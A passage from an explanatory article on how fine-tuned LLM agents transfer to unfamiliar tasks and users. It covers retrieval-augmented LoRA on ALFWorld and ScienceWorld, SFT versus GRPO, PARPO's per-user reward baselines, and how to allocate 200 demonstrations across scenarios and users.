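| ALFWorld | Gemma 3-4B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B | 23.0% | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 3.3% | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
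| ScienceWorld | Ministral 3-8B | 5.1% | 18.8% | 15.6% | 28.1% | 42.2% |
| ScienceWorld | Gemma 3-4B | 4.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 3.1% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 29.7% |

Ferraz and colleagues describe the performance of ordinary LoRA on the unfamiliar tasks as a collapse. In ALFWorld, for instance, Ministral completed 98.6% of familiar tasks but only 34.4% of unfamiliar ones. Compared with the untrained model, though, its success rose by 90 points on familiar tasks and by 34 on unfamiliar ones, so more than a third of the gain carried over. Qwen 2.5-7B kept none of its 51-point gain. (The researchers suspect that this model had met ALFWorld tasks before, which could explain its high starting score.)

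Training with retrieval removed most of the difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld. Gemma's results are the clearest evidence that the model has to learn to use the retrieved episodes. Retrieval hardly helped Gemma before training or after ordinary LoRA training, but Gemma completed 73.8% of the tasks after training with retrieval. The method worked less well in ScienceWorld, where Gemma didn't improve.

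In ALFWorld, the method improves on ordinary LoRA by 54 to 72 points, which is far too much to be due to chance differences between individual tasks. But the 61 test tasks include only three kinds of task, so it is less certain how much the method would help with a fourth kind.

### What the model learns from the episodes

Ferraz and colleagues also changed the contents of the store without retraining the model. The table gives Ministral's success on the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs.

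| Episodes in the store | LoRA, retrieval added afterwards | LoRA trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Familiar kinds of task only | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Failed attempts at the test tasks | 31.1% | 60.7% |
| Five for each unfamiliar kind | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| About 1,800 by a larger language model | 65.6% | 90.2% |
| About 1,800 by a scripted expert | 68.3% | 91.8% |

Training with retrieval had no advantage when the store of episodes was empty. The model had learned to follow and adapt an example, rather than learning a better general procedure for unfamiliar tasks. Retrieval therefore makes handling a new scenario more like handling a new user, because the information the model needs is now in the prompt. This fits the explanation that models learn to use whatever varies in their training prompts, since the retrieved episodes differed between training examples.

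The result with failed attempts is surprising, because none of the stored episodes showed a successful solution. The trained model succeeds almost a third of the time without any episodes, so these attempts probably came from the untrained model, which failed every task. They may have helped by showing where objects were or which actions didn't work. In ScienceWorld, however, adding the model's earlier attempts lowered its scores.

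For Anna's picnic, this suggests that a developer could add a few recorded picnic orders to the store instead of retraining the assistant. The assistant would still do poorly on a request unlike anything in the store. Each stored episode also makes the prompt longer, so running the model costs more.

Hao and colleagues could test this idea in ETAPP with a small change, replacing the fixed worked example in the ReAct prompt with a retrieved demonstration similar to each request, in both training and testing. It is an open question whether the benefit would carry over from simulated households to personal assistants.

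### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summed up the result as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to Lin and colleagues, models trained on demonstrations did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the instructions or observations changed. Models that were then trained with RL handled these changes better.

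A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the reward $r_i$ for each of several attempts at a task with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training then favours attempts whose advantage, $A_i$, is positive. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it tends to stay closer to its original behaviour than a model that imitates someone else's answers. Studies that Lin and colleagues cite give this as a reason why the model may forget less.

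Lin and colleagues repeated part of the earlier comparison. Once they varied the previously fixed prompts and added reasoning traces, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on both of their games. The traces came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the result shows that imitation can transfer well given good demonstrations, but not that developers can produce those demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

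Ren and colleagues found something similar in maths. They trained the same model with SFT and with GRPO on the same problems, for 640 updates each, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. However, the SFT run had the advantage of solutions from a larger model, while in the GRPO run the model had to find its own, and the two runs used different amounts of computation. The researchers don't claim that SFT is better in general, but the slogan from 2025 no longer holds as a general rule either.

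### Separate rewards for tasks and preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can't check whether a picnic order suits a particular user as easily as it can check a maths answer. Zhang and colleagues propose PARPO, which gives each attempt two rewards, one for the quality of the work and one for how well it fits the user's preferences.

For quality, PARPO uses the GRPO formula. For preferences, it also tracks each user's usual reward, with a running average $m_u$ and variance $v_u$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

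$$A_i^{\text{pers}}=\frac{R_i^{\text{pers}}-b_u}{\sqrt{v_u}},\qquad b_u=\max\left(\bar R^{\text{pers}},\; m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\right)$$

where $\bar R^{\text{pers}}$ is the group's average preference reward and $\gamma$ is a constant. A weighted sum of the two advantages then determines how training changes the model.

Suppose Anna's preference rewards are usually around 0.8 and Ben's around 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If training compared both users' rewards with a shared average of 0.55, it would treat a reward of 0.45 for Ben as bad and 0.7 for Anna as good, even though Ben's is higher than usual and Anna's is lower. With a separate baseline at each user's usual level, Ben's advantage is 1.5 and Anna's is -1.

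The second term in the maximum matters when a whole group of attempts goes badly. If Ben's attempts average 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1, his baseline stays at 0.2, so an attempt that earns 0.15 still counts as bad. (Zhang and colleagues describe this term as keeping the baseline from rising too far above the user's usual level, but the formula sets a minimum.)

Zhang and colleagues report that their full system beat strong alternatives on ETAPP, on a harder version called ETAPP-Hard, and on tasks from a large Chinese e-commerce platform. Higher overall scores are not evidence of transfer, because the gains could come from users and instructions the model was trained on. Showing transfer would require scores on users or instructions kept out of training.

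PARPO's separate rewards should mainly help a model serve users with different preferences, since they don't supply the steps for a new scenario. The system also has a memory that stores skills with their related users, tools and scenarios, and retrieves relevant skills for each request. The memory seems more likely to help with new scenarios, for the same reason that retrieved episodes do.

### How to spend 200 demonstrations

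A developer who expects requests from 50 scenarios and can collect 200 demonstrations could cover 10 scenarios with 20 users each, or 40 scenarios with 5 users each. If requests are spread evenly over the scenarios, ETAPP's results allow a rough estimate of which plan would serve new users better.

If a share $f$ of the requests comes from scenarios in the training data, the average gain for new users is

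$$\bar G=f\,G_{01}+(1-f)\,G_{00}$$

where $G_{01}$ and $G_{00}$ are, as before, the gains for unseen users on seen and unseen scenarios. With ETAPP's gains under ReAct, the estimates are as follows.

| Score | 20 users, 10 scenarios | 5 users, 40 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Personalisation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Proactivity | 0.75 | 1.10 |

More scenarios give the larger gain on every score, but the difference is substantial only for proactivity, the score that memorised steps may inflate. The estimate also assumes that the model learns as well from five users per scenario as from twenty. If it doesn't, the second plan would still have the advantage as long as the gain in proactivity on seen scenarios, estimated at 1.22, stayed above about 0.78 and the gain on unseen scenarios didn't change.

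The developer can include both many users and many scenarios, because not every user needs to appear with every scenario. With 16 users and 50 scenarios, she could pair each scenario with four users. That also takes 200 demonstrations and gives each user 12 or 13 scenarios.

The four users for each scenario should want different things, so that the model can't memorise one answer and ignore the profile. In the GenTool experiments, pairing each request with different tools largely prevented this kind of memorising, so a few contrasting users per scenario may be enough.

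Some assistants will need training data that covers more users. If users differ in the steps they want, such as whether the assistant asks them to approve each purchase, the demonstrations have to cover those differences too. An assistant that has to infer preferences from past behaviour, like Singh and colleagues' model, probably needs data from many more people than 200 demonstrations can cover.

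All of this is inferred from experiments designed to answer other questions. The closest test of variety under a fixed training budget is Tang and colleagues' ToolAlpaca experiment, in which training on a wider range of tools raised the score on unseen tools. That supports covering more scenarios, although the experiment didn't vary the number of users.
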